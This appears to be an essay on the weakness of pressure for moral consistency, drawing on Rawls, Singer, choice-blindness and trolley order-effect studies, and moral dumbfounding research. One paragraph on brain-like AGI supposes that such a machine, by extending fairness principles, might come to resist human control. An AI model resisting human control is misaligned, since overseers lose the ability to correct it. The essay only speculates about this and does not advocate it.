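# How weak the pressure for moral consistency is in human reasoning, and whether other minds would feel it more

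## What moral consistency is and what it is supposed to do

Moral consistency is agreement among a person's moral judgements, principles and conduct. Above all, it means judging relevantly similar cases alike. People are often inconsistent without minding. Suppose a man thinks it is dishonest for a shop to keep ten pounds that a customer overpaid by mistake, but fine for a customer to keep ten pounds too much in change. When a friend compares the two cases for him, he agrees that the sum and the mistake are the same, says he supposes that is a bit odd, and keeps both opinions.

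He could have defended himself by saying that a shop can bear the loss more easily than a customer can. That might be a relevant difference, and it would have committed him to returning the money to a stallholder poorer than himself. But he offers no difference. Whether moral argument can lead people, or other reasoning agents, to conclusions they did not start with depends a good deal on how typical this man is.

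### Four kinds of inconsistency

The man's two opinions about the ten pounds are a case-case inconsistency, which means that he reaches different verdicts on two cases he has no relevant reason to distinguish. He can be inconsistent in this way without holding any theory of honesty.

A verdict can also clash with a general principle the same person holds. The moral philosopher Peter Singer (1981) borrows an example from Plato in *The Expanding Circle*. Someone says justice means paying your debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lent you a weapon, has since gone mad, and now wants it back. Few people would think justice requires handing it over, so the speaker has to rethink the principle or the verdict.

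People can hold moral judgements that are consistent with one another and still not act on them. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) asks his students to imagine passing a child who is drowning in a pond. They agree that they ought to pull the child out, even if it ruins their clothes, and most agree that they have the same duty to a distant child they could save at a similar cost. Singer adds that many of them still do not do what they acknowledge they ought to do.

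Inconsistency over time needs more care, because changing one's mind is not a fault. Suppose the man with the ten pounds takes a job as a cashier and learns that cashiers there have to make up any shortfall out of their wages. He now thinks customers should hand back extra change. His new view contradicts his old one, but he no longer holds the old one, and he can say what he learned in between. It would be different if he went back to his old view the week he left the job and could point to no change except that he was a customer again.

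Philosophers usually count consistency among the chief virtues of a moral outlook. Hämäläinen, in *Inconsistency in Ethics*, grants that it helps people to be clear and to answer for what they think, but argues that inconsistency is also useful because it lets people respond to different needs and situations and helps moral views adapt when conditions change. This argument has some merit, since a person who resolves every conflict as soon as it appears will sometimes discard the judgement that was right.

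### Reflective equilibrium

The standard account in moral philosophy of how to settle a conflict between a principle and a verdict comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who developed it in two stages.

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, starts with "competent judges", people who are normally intelligent, reasonably informed, willing to reconsider, and able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He keeps only their considered judgements about right and wrong. For a verdict to count, the judge must have nothing to gain or fear from it, must have looked into the facts and heard the parties, and must feel sure. Competent judges must also give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. And the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since nobody can honestly test a principle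 against verdicts it produced. Rawls then looks for principles that would yield the same verdicts, case by case, for anyone who applied them intelligently.

So far, the principles have been tested against the verdicts. Rawls then adds a test in the other direction, in which people sometimes keep the principle and revise the verdict. For example, people often condemn others for traits of character while also accepting that nobody deserves moral condemnation for a trait he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise. Rawls writes that when people are shown this conflict, they frequently decide on reflection that the blame was the mistake, but he gives no evidence that this is frequent.

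*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, introduced the name "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Rawls treats even the firmest convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, as only provisional fixed points. The equilibrium may not last, because a new case can upset it. Rawls declines to say whether there is one equilibrium or several, and he allows that where people begin and the route their reflection takes may affect where they end.

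In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their existing judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society, and may change their views radically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that when a principle conflicts with a judgement, a philosopher may revise the principle or "bite the bullet" and revise the judgement. The method does not favour either. Even an elegant principle won't change a person's judgements unless they find it convincing.

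So reflective equilibrium is a standard for justifying moral views, not a forecast of what people do. Rawls said as much in 1951, when he set aside the question of how to make his method psychologically effective. He later guessed that people are especially likely to give up a judgement for the sake of a principle when they can find an explanation that undermines their confidence in the old judgement, and when they find that they can accept the new one. If so, the conflict between judgement and principle is only part of what leads people to change their minds.

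### Singer's escalator of reason

Singer makes a bolder claim about what reasoning does to people. In *The Expanding Circle* he compares it to an escalator, because someone who steps on meaning to go a short way cannot tell in advance where the ride will end. One of his examples is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who opened Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible, read the proof, followed it back to the theorems it rested on, and ended up convinced. Another is that the people who first cut notches in sticks to keep a tally had no idea that counting would lead to irrational numbers.

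On Singer's account, ethics developed in the same way. It began with the evolved readiness of social animals to help kin and return favours. Language and reasoning then let members of a group ask each other for reasons. If a woman says that she may take another person's nuts but nobody may take hers, she has to explain the difference, and "because it benefits me" will not satisfy the rest of the group. She needs a reason that everyone could accept. A warrior, for example, might say that his skill in fighting entitles him to a bigger share. That reason applies to anyone who fights as well as he does, and his own share will shrink when he weakens.

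By the next stage of Singer's escalator, members of the group accept that "it benefits me" or "it benefits my village" does not justify anything. But they still treat outsiders worse, and if their only reason is that the outsiders belong to another society, they are relying on the kind of reason they have rejected among themselves. Singer holds that reasoning beings, in so far as they reason, will not tolerate this inconsistency and will come to give equal weight to the interests of all human beings, and eventually of every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

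The warrior's case shows where the demand for consistency is weakest. His reason is impartial in form but happens to favour warriors. A group can give the same kind of reason for favouring itself over outsiders, such as that they do not share its burdens or cannot be trusted, without ever falling back on "they are not us". The demand for consistency does not settle whether such reasons are good.

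Singer is also more cautious about individuals than his escalator metaphor suggests. He says the wish to avoid inconsistency is newer in our species than the wish to look after oneself and one's family, which often overrides it. Writing around 1980, he notes that 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and that many of them undoubtedly reasoned at least as well as some of the donors. He makes a stronger claim about groups, drawing on the economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in America. Myrdal observed that people are not left alone with their rationalisations, because others keep exposing conflicts they would rather hide.

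The historical record fits Singer's account, but it also fits Edward Westermarck's. Westermarck, an earlier writer on the origin of morals, attributed the widening of moral concern to sympathy, which widened as communities grew from villages into nations. Singer replies that both accounts can be true. That is fair, but it means we can't tell from the widening alone how much consistency contributed to it.

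### The extension argument

Singer's account describes a change over centuries that ends in equal concern for everyone. The extension argument, reconstructed below, is more specific. It concerns a single agent that comes to value liberty, which it did not value at the start. In the first step, an innate drive is a built-in source of reward or aversion, as opposed to a goal the agent learns during its life.

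1. Innate drives toward fairness and reciprocity make the agent judge some treatment unfair.
2. The agent holds that judgement as a general principle.
3. It notices that a new case, such as keeping someone under another's control, falls under the principle.
4. Noticing this moves it to end the conflict between the principle and its existing attitude to the case.
5. It ends the conflict by extending the principle to the new case, and does not narrow the principle to keep the case out.
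6. The new conclusion guides what it does.

A girl might resent the way her brother divides a cake and come to think that nobody should impose on others terms they would refuse for themselves. Years later she meets a servant who may not leave the house without her employer's permission, an arrangement she has always taken for granted. She sees that the employer would never accept it for himself. This bothers her, and she decides that the arrangement is wrong and helps the servant leave. She came to defend the servant's liberty by applying a principle she had formed about dividing a cake, without anyone having instilled a love of liberty in her.

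The extension argument also matters for AI. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's. In *Two paths forward*, he considers building one with edited versions of human social drives, though it would be hard to guarantee what values would result. If the argument holds for such a machine, the machine might come to resist human control, or to respect the freedom of others, without a built-in drive to do either.

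That happens only if all six steps succeed. If each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about one time in four. An agent can be good at five of the steps and still fail at the sixth.

An agent may be good at generalising but lack the drive that would make it see anything as unfair, and so have no unfairness to generalise from. Or it may have the drive but never get beyond the single case, like the dog in Singer's comparison that growls at one stranger and wags its tail at another without having to justify the difference. The outcome also depends on how the principle is worded. If the girl had concluded from the cake that shares should match contributions, she could have applied that principle consistently all her life and found nothing wrong with the servant's position, as long as the wages matched the work. A principle of equal treatment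 need not lead to liberty either, since a household in which everyone is equally confined satisfies it.

An agent who reasons soundly can fail to notice an inconsistency simply because the two cases never come up together. Even after noticing it, the agent may feel no need to act on the discovery. Singer appeals here to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that conflicting thoughts or acts cause discomfort and that this discomfort pushes people to reduce the conflict. The man with the ten pounds noticed his inconsistency but felt hardly any discomfort, and he is not unusual. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged matched pairs of moral cases and then got a chance to reconsider. Openly recognising an inconsistency was neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing it. An agent can also sincerely accept the new conclusion and carry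 on as before, as many of Singer's students did.

That leaves the choice between extending and narrowing, where logic gives less help than people tend to assume. The girl holds three things when she meets the servant:

- It is wrong to impose terms that one would refuse for oneself.
- The employer's control over the servant imposes such terms.
- The employer's control over the servant is not wrong.

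Any two of these rule out the third, so she has to give up at least one to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which. If she gives up her verdict on the servant, she extends the principle by accepting its new conclusion. If she restricts or drops the principle to avoid that conclusion, she narrows it, perhaps by deciding that it covers only family and equals. She can also dispute the middle statement, for instance by saying that the employer would happily live on those terms. If that is true, her principle and verdict never conflicted, but if it is an excuse, it has the same effect as narrowing the principle.

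The man with the ten pounds has a similar choice. He could start returning extra change, or he could decide that shops may keep overpayments too. Either would make him consistent, but the second would lower his standard of honesty. Narrowing a principle is sometimes sensible, though. In Socrates' example of the friend who has gone mad, repaying the debt would mean handing him a weapon, so it makes sense to narrow the principle about paying debts.

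One of Singer's historical examples shows both moves in under thirty years. The law in many parts of Europe once barred foreigners from inheriting property. The French National Assembly abolished the bar in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the new right to foreigners whose own countries gave foreigners the same right. France lifted that restriction in 1819. Singer reads the episode as progress that reciprocity only briefly delayed, and over the whole period he is right. But the restricted law was also consistent, because a country can apply the principle "We will treat your citizens as you treat ours" to every other country alike.

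Fairness is also a principle of reciprocity, and reciprocity is one of the drives from which the extension argument starts. The innate dispositions that make an agent object to unfair treatment therefore also give it a respectable way to narrow the principle later, by limiting fairness to those who can return it. This could exclude someone wholly under another's control, who usually has very little to offer in return.

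## Whether people notice and repair conflicts among their moral judgements

Once an agent has noticed a conflict and wants to resolve it, it has to choose between extending a principle and narrowing it. Noticing the conflict is step 3 of the extension argument, and wanting to resolve it is step 4. Psychologists have tested both, mostly by giving people pairs of cases that ought to get the same verdict. Their participants have an easier task than the girl in the example, because the experimenter has already picked out the two cases. She had to see for herself that a principle about sharing cake was relevant to a servant.

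### Noticing inconsistency in oneself and in others

People are better at spotting inconsistency in other people's moral judgements than in their own. Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own*, found this in two online experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population. Participants reviewed judgements for consistency. The gap also appeared for non-moral judgements, so wanting to look like a good person can't be its only cause.

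The obvious explanation is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach, since few people want to find that they have contradicted themselves. Motivated reasoning supposedly weakens when people have to account for their judgements to others, but when the researchers varied this in the second experiment, it made no difference. That counts against deliberate self-flattery, but having to account for their judgements wouldn't stop people who don't know they are going easy on themselves.

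Participants also spent longer on other people's judgements than on their own, but the extra time accounted for only a small part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that people know their own reasons for treating two cases differently but have to guess at other people's, so they would see inconsistency where there is only a reason they haven't thought of. Luptáková and colleagues took low confidence as a sign that this was happening and found no support for the explanation. The test is not very strong, because someone who has overlooked another person's reason will often feel sure that there is none.

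These results fit Myrdal's observation that other people keep exposing conflicts we would rather hide. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers conclude that people should ask others to scrutinise their moral views, even when only their own beliefs are at stake. This supports Singer's account, in which groups argue with one another over centuries, better than it supports the extension argument, which depends on a single agent catching the conflict by itself.

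### Defending an opinion one did not give

People can even miss a direct contradiction between what they said a few minutes ago and what they are saying now. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people walking through a park a survey on a clipboard. Participants rated twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as one on whether a society should put the welfare of its citizens above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about controversies then in the Swedish news.

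After rating the statements, participants turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. By then, a slip of paper had come off that page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different wording underneath. The new wording reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

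Participants caught slightly under half of these reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one. Fifty-three per cent went on to argue clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement, as judged unanimously by three raters who did not know the original view. Participants also missed reversals of views they held fairly strongly: the undetected reversals had an average rating of 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the direction, and participants missed 31.4 per cent of reversals even where they had marked a 1 or a 9, the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

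Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists earlier demonstrations with judgements of faces, consumer goods and political preferences.

These people may still have cared about consistency. They had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in themselves, and a person who cares about consistency might well defend a statement they believe they agreed with. They failed to notice that the words on the page didn't match whatever conviction had led them to make the mark. Hall and colleagues also point out that some flexibility may be sensible on questions as complicated as the ones they asked.

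The extension argument, though, has a problem earlier, at step 2, where the girl has to keep her principle from childhood until she meets the servant. If she could replace it with its opposite in an afternoon without noticing, it would be unlikely to change her mind about anything years later.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

If catching inconsistencies is a skill, professional philosophers should have it. Much of the research that tests them for it uses the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can turn a switch to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people think pushing the man is wrong, but many accept turning the switch.

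The doctrine of double effect gives a respectable reason for treating the two cases differently. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The man's death in Push is the means of saving the five, while the death in Switch is a side effect, so a philosopher can approve of Switch and condemn Push without being inconsistent. But her verdict on Switch should not depend on whether she read about Push first.

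People's judgements about moral dilemmas can depend on the order in which they see them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all of them. Two of the dilemmas were Push, in which someone pushes a person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and Switch, in which someone diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) explains that seeing Push first affects judgements of Switch more than the reverse. People who see Push first tend to condemn both actions. People who see Switch first tend to approve of it but still condemn Push.

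The pressure for consistency may be part of the reason that people's verdict on one case affects their verdict on the next. Schwitzgebel writes in a reply to a reader that he and Cushman suspect this, and Uhlmann and colleagues found a similar carry-over from a first verdict to a second in a within-person study. If Schwitzgebel and Cushman are right, people do try to treat like cases alike, but they do it by matching their second verdict to their first. Two people with the same inclinations could then both try to be consistent and still disagree about Switch if they saw the cases in different orders.

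In the trolley results, condemnation seems to carry over from one case to the next more easily than approval does, but this pattern is not general. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (*Philosophical Psychology*, 2025) reports that the order effect disappears or runs equally in both directions when the dilemma involves sacrificing an object.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, who rated the cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch got an average of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The average for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. Twenty-four per cent of participants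 gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. The order affected philosophers no less than the others.

The order of the cases affected philosophers no less if they already knew the trolley problem, as 77 per cent did, or said they'd had a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among the 99 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share rating the two cases the same rose from 26 per cent when Switch came first to 56 per cent when it came second. This increase was larger than among other philosophers, although the difference may be due to chance.

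Half the participants also had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, and the order effect was just as large. But only 39 per cent of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of those who got no such instructions. Thinking longer made people more inclined to draw a distinction. This is a difficulty for the extension argument, because an agent that reflects on whether a new case falls under an old principle may find a reason to say that it doesn't. The experiment can't show whether the participants' reasons were good ones.

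Philosophers also answer differently when the same facts are worded differently. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme is certain to save 200, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79 per cent when they were described in terms of people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

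Mandel has argued that such answers might be rational, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact, so the effect should have been smaller among them, but it was not. They add that if the wording changed the meaning, it should have mattered as much in the second scenario as in the first. Instead, people's second answers were less extreme, as if they were partly sticking to their earlier choice.

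Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report slightly more favourable results for philosophers. They tested five framing effects and found an overall effect in both moral philosophers and laypeople, with no significant difference in size. In one scenario, about a man who can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, the choice between the words "saved" and "killed" significantly affected laypeople's judgements but not philosophers'. One of the researchers conceded in a reply to a reader that this result for laypeople would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Philosophers may therefore have an advantage in some cases, but nobody can predict which ones.

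The effect of order on philosophers' verdicts about cases is solid, but the evidence that it also shifts the principles they accept is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who had seen Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of scenarios to favour the same answer, the gap widened to 70 against 28 per cent. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill lies more in finding principles to rationalise one's verdicts than in applying principles consistently. The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect, with endorsement at 59 per cent when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. However, the later questionnaire differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to settle the matter.

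Philosophers who show an order effect each saw the cases in only one order, and the inconsistency appears when researchers compare people who saw different orders. The philosophers could not have found it by checking their present opinions against each other, so they haven't exactly failed to notice a contradiction. A person can hold a consistent set of views but would have held a different consistent set if the examples had come in another order. Rawls allowed for something like this when he said that the route people's reflection takes may affect where they end up.

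### What people do with a second chance

The man with the ten pounds kept both his opinions after his friend compared the two cases. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* did somewhat better on average. In the main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers designed the cases in each pair to be morally equivalent, so a consistent person would rate them the same.

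Everyone then rated the cases again, in one of three ways. Some participants saw them one at a time (separate evaluation). Others saw both cases of a pair on one screen (joint evaluation). The rest also had joint evaluation, but the researchers first showed them their earlier answers and asked whether those answers were consistent.

In the first round, 62 per cent of the paired responses were inconsistent. This figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it was, because it counts every pair whose ratings differed at all, even a 4 and a 5. The researchers also added up the differences across each person's five pairs to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. The average score was 5.16, or about one point per pair.

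In the second round, participants fully resolved 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and brought the ratings closer together in another 17 per cent. They left the difference unchanged in 30 per cent and made it bigger in 7 per cent. The results depended on how they saw the cases:

| | One case at a time | Side by side | Side by side, after a question about consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
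| Partly resolved | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Made worse | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average of each person's fall in score | 23% | 38% | 48% |

Some of the improvement in the inconsistent pairs would have happened by chance. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and not always for a reason. Rehren (2020) compared moral judgements that people gave at different times and found that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the differences. Suppose a woman thinks two cases are equally bad and would usually give both a 4, but today she gives one of them a 5, so the researchers record an inconsistent pair. Next time she will probably give two 4s, and she will seem to have repaired an inconsistency even though her view of the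 cases has not changed.

The same random variation also causes some pairs that matched by chance the first time to drift apart. Looking only at the pairs that began as inconsistent captures the chance improvements but misses the chance deteriorations. The average inconsistency score avoids this problem because it covers all the pairs. If people's answers had merely varied at random as much in the second round as in the first, the score would have stayed at about 5. It fell to 3.16, so something other than chance made people more consistent.

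This need not reflect a wish for consistency. People who read a case for the second time may understand it better and rate it more carefully, which would bring their ratings of equivalent cases closer together whether or not they compared them. That may explain some of the 23 per cent fall among people who saw the cases one at a time, although they could also have remembered the matching case from the first round. The clearest evidence that comparison matters is the gap of 15 percentage points between this group and the people who saw the pairs side by side. The gap is statistically significant but modest (Cohen's d of 0.27, meaning the two groups' averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart).

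Participants may also take two cases on one screen as a hint that their answers should match. But if they were mainly trying to please the researchers, asking them directly whether their answers were consistent should have had a much stronger effect, and there is no strong evidence that it added anything. The score fell by 48 per cent with the question and 38 per cent without it, which is not a significant difference (p = .069). The falls are closer, at 46 and 42 per cent, if one compares the group averages instead of averaging each person's percentage. Participants who got the question fully resolved no more of their inconsistent pairs than those who didn't, and left slightly more of them unchanged.

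This result is surprising if people put up with inconsistency mainly because they haven't noticed it, since the researchers had pointed out the possible conflict and asked about it. Openly recognising an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but they still left a sizeable share of the recognised ones unresolved. Those who reduced an inconsistency without acknowledging it may have seen the cases together, realised that one rating was too harsh, and corrected it as they would a mistake in arithmetic.

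Some participants may also have disagreed with the researchers about which cases were equivalent. Anyone who sees a relevant difference between two cases has no inconsistency to repair, whatever their score. The same difficulty arises with principles. For her doctoral thesis, *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, Luptáková (2025) asked 389 people in the UK how they would ration health care. Forty-four per cent did not always give priority to the more severely ill when the two groups of patients were the same size. Health planners commonly use that principle, but these participants were inconsistent only if they held it themselves.

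Joint evaluation can itself change which features of a case people attend to. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged cases separately, they thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two together, the ranking reversed. This is probably because the number of people saved is hard to evaluate in isolation but easy to compare, while direct killing looks bad in both settings. Joint evaluation is a good way to find inconsistencies between cases that really are alike. But if the cases differ in two respects, it may just shift people's emphasis from one to the other, and consistency doesn't determine which emphasis to trust.

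The scores in *Fallible but improvable* also don't show which way people revised their judgements. A pair rated 2 and 5 becomes consistent if the person changes the 2 to a 5, the 5 to a 2, or both to the same number in between. The man with the ten pounds would get the same perfect score whichever of his two opinions he gave up.

### Whether inconsistency is uncomfortable

Singer proposed that people repair inconsistencies because cognitive dissonance is uncomfortable. If that discomfort is strong and automatic, step 4 of the extension argument needs little further support.

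In a classic type of experiment on dissonance, researchers have students write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees, and then measure their opinion. They tell some students that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. Unlike the students who could have refused, those who had no choice can tell themselves that they only did what they were told. The theory therefore predicts that the students with a free choice will feel more dissonance and will change their opinion more to reduce it (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024, *When replication fails*).

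In 2024, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues published a repeat of one of these experiments with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students who could choose whether to write the essay changed their opinions no more than students who had no choice. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis says this casts doubt on how well induced-compliance experiments like this one support cognitive dissonance theory.

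Students who argued for a position they opposed ended up closer to it than students who wrote about something neutral. The theory attributes this shift to discomfort, but ordinary persuasion could also explain it, since someone who spends time thinking up arguments for higher fees may find a few of them quite good. Researchers varied how free the students were to refuse in order to separate the two explanations, but this did not produce the predicted effect.

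The theory's defenders can point to evidence that people who write an essay against their own view shift towards the essay's position only if they report having felt free to choose whether to write it. The prediction could therefore still be right if the instructions failed to make some students feel free. But researchers can't assign that feeling at random, and a student who already half agreed with the essay might both feel freer about writing it and be easier to persuade.

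The free-choice experiment, another common test of dissonance, has problems too. People rate several items, choose between two that they like about equally, and then rate them again. They usually rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower than before, supposedly to feel better about the choice. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* notes that researchers have raised many concerns about this procedure's validity. One difficulty resembles the problem with the inconsistent pairs. A person's choice is a clue to which item she liked better all along, so her later ratings may move apart even if choosing didn't change her preferences.

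Inconsistency may still be uncomfortable, since these experiments mostly concern people who act against their opinions or choose between goods, which is different from holding two conflicting moral verdicts. But given these results, the extension argument can't rely on psychology for a strong, well-tested motive. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* must have had some motive, because their answers became more consistent. It may have been discomfort, a wish to answer carefully, or the recognition that one of two ratings was wrong.

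People also differ in how much they care about consistency. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom developed the Preference for Consistency scale in 1995 to measure this as a trait, and some people score much lower on it than others. An average can therefore combine people who feel a good deal of pressure with others who feel hardly any. In *Fallible but improvable*, inconsistency scores fell by an average of 38 per cent among people who saw the pairs of equivalent cases side by side, but the standard deviation was 58.5 percentage points. Since no score can fall by more than 100 per cent, a spread that wide around that average means that some people became less consistent.

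When people can easily see a conflict and lose nothing by repairing it, the pressure for consistency is real but moderate. People who saw the pairs side by side fully resolved about half of their inconsistencies and left a quarter unchanged, and some of the repairs were due to chance. The whole extension argument succeeds about one time in five if steps 3 and 4 together succeed about half the time and each of the other four steps succeeds four times in five, as in the earlier illustration.

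Even that probably overstates what people do on their own, because the experimenters had found the matching cases, put them together and asked for a fresh answer. Horne and colleagues also found that a single counterexample can lead people to revise a moral belief, so the girl may resolve a conflict by giving up her principle, which would leave the servant no better off. And the participants could repair an inconsistency by moving a mark on a scale, whereas the girl has to fall out with the servant's employer.

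## Moral dumbfounding and judgements kept without reasons

In step 2 of the extension argument, the girl holds her complaint about the cake as a general principle. But she might only feel that her brother divided the cake wrongly, and then she would have nothing to apply to the servant years later. People can compare two matched cases without a principle because the cases look alike, but a cake and a servant have almost nothing in common except the principle.

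Psychologists have argued about whether principles lie behind people's moral judgements mainly by studying moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a judgement they cannot give a reason for.

### The original interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about thirty American undergraduates. Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, who have sex once while on holiday together in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another story, a research assistant in a pathology laboratory takes home and eats flesh from a body the laboratory is about to discard.

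The researchers tried to write these stories so that nobody is harmed. According to the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, the researchers also used a control, the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug that may save his dying wife. Two other tasks had nothing to do with morality. In one, the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach into a drink and invited the participant to try the drink.

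The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a participant objected that Julie might have a child with a genetic disorder, the interviewer pointed out that she had used contraception. If a participant called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that this didn't make it wrong. The researchers looked for people who dropped their arguments, seemed confused, said the act was "just wrong", or admitted that they couldn't explain their view.

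At the start of the study, 20 per cent of participants thought that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32 per cent thought so. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, take the 68 per cent who still disapproved as the study's estimate of dumbfounding. That estimate is surely too high, because some of those people may have disapproved for a reason that the interviewer hadn't answered.

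The study came out as a departmental report at Lund University and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Cillian McHugh's doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), describes it as the only direct evidence for a phenomenon that had influenced several theories of moral judgement.

### The social intuitionist model

The best known of those theories is the social intuitionist model, which Haidt (2001) introduced in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* with the story of Julie and Mark. According to the model, moral judgements usually come from intuition. A feeling that something is right or wrong appears suddenly, and the person isn't aware of having taken any steps to reach it. Reasoning is slower and takes conscious effort, and it mostly starts after the person has made a judgement and needs to justify it to someone. Haidt compares people who reason this way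 to lawyers building a case.

Haidt's model has six links, and he thinks four of them account for most moral judgement: intuition, justification, persuasion and social influence. An event triggers an intuition, which produces a judgement, and the person then looks for arguments to support it. Those arguments can influence other people, mainly by triggering new intuitions in them. People also adopt a judgement simply because their friends hold it.

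The other two links take place within one person's mind. Someone can reason their way to a conclusion that goes against their intuition, but Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak. They can also imagine themselves in another person's place and feel a new intuition that competes with the old one.

Haidt says he is describing how people judge, not how they should, and he presents his model only as a plausible alternative to older theories. Much of the evidence fits both the model and those theories. For example, people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. This belief may be why they oppose abortion, or they may have first felt that abortion was wrong and then adopted the belief to support the feeling.

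If Haidt is right, the girl probably came up with her principle to win the argument about the cake. She would have no particular reason to remember it when she met the servant. She could still change her mind about the servant by imagining what it would be like to need permission to leave the house. But then sympathy would have changed her mind, much as Westermarck thought it had widened moral concern, and consistency might have played no part.

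### Whether the participants had reasons after all

Royzman and colleagues suspected that participants had good reasons for condemning Julie and Mark, including that they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83), but much less believable that the relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone (20).

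The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could choose reasons from a list of possible harms and add their own. The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions and told 19 of the 21 to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the disapproving students went from giving an average of 2.0 listed reasons to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong.

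Most of these students showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had given answers that conflicted with this, and all of them agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless. Some had also dropped reasons the interviewer's argument didn't address. Ten students had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, an objection that doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt, but seven of them ended up saying they had no strong reason.

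In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who were truly dumbfounded. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester and excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. This left 14 students with neither reason to condemn Julie and Mark, and ten of the 14 didn't condemn them.

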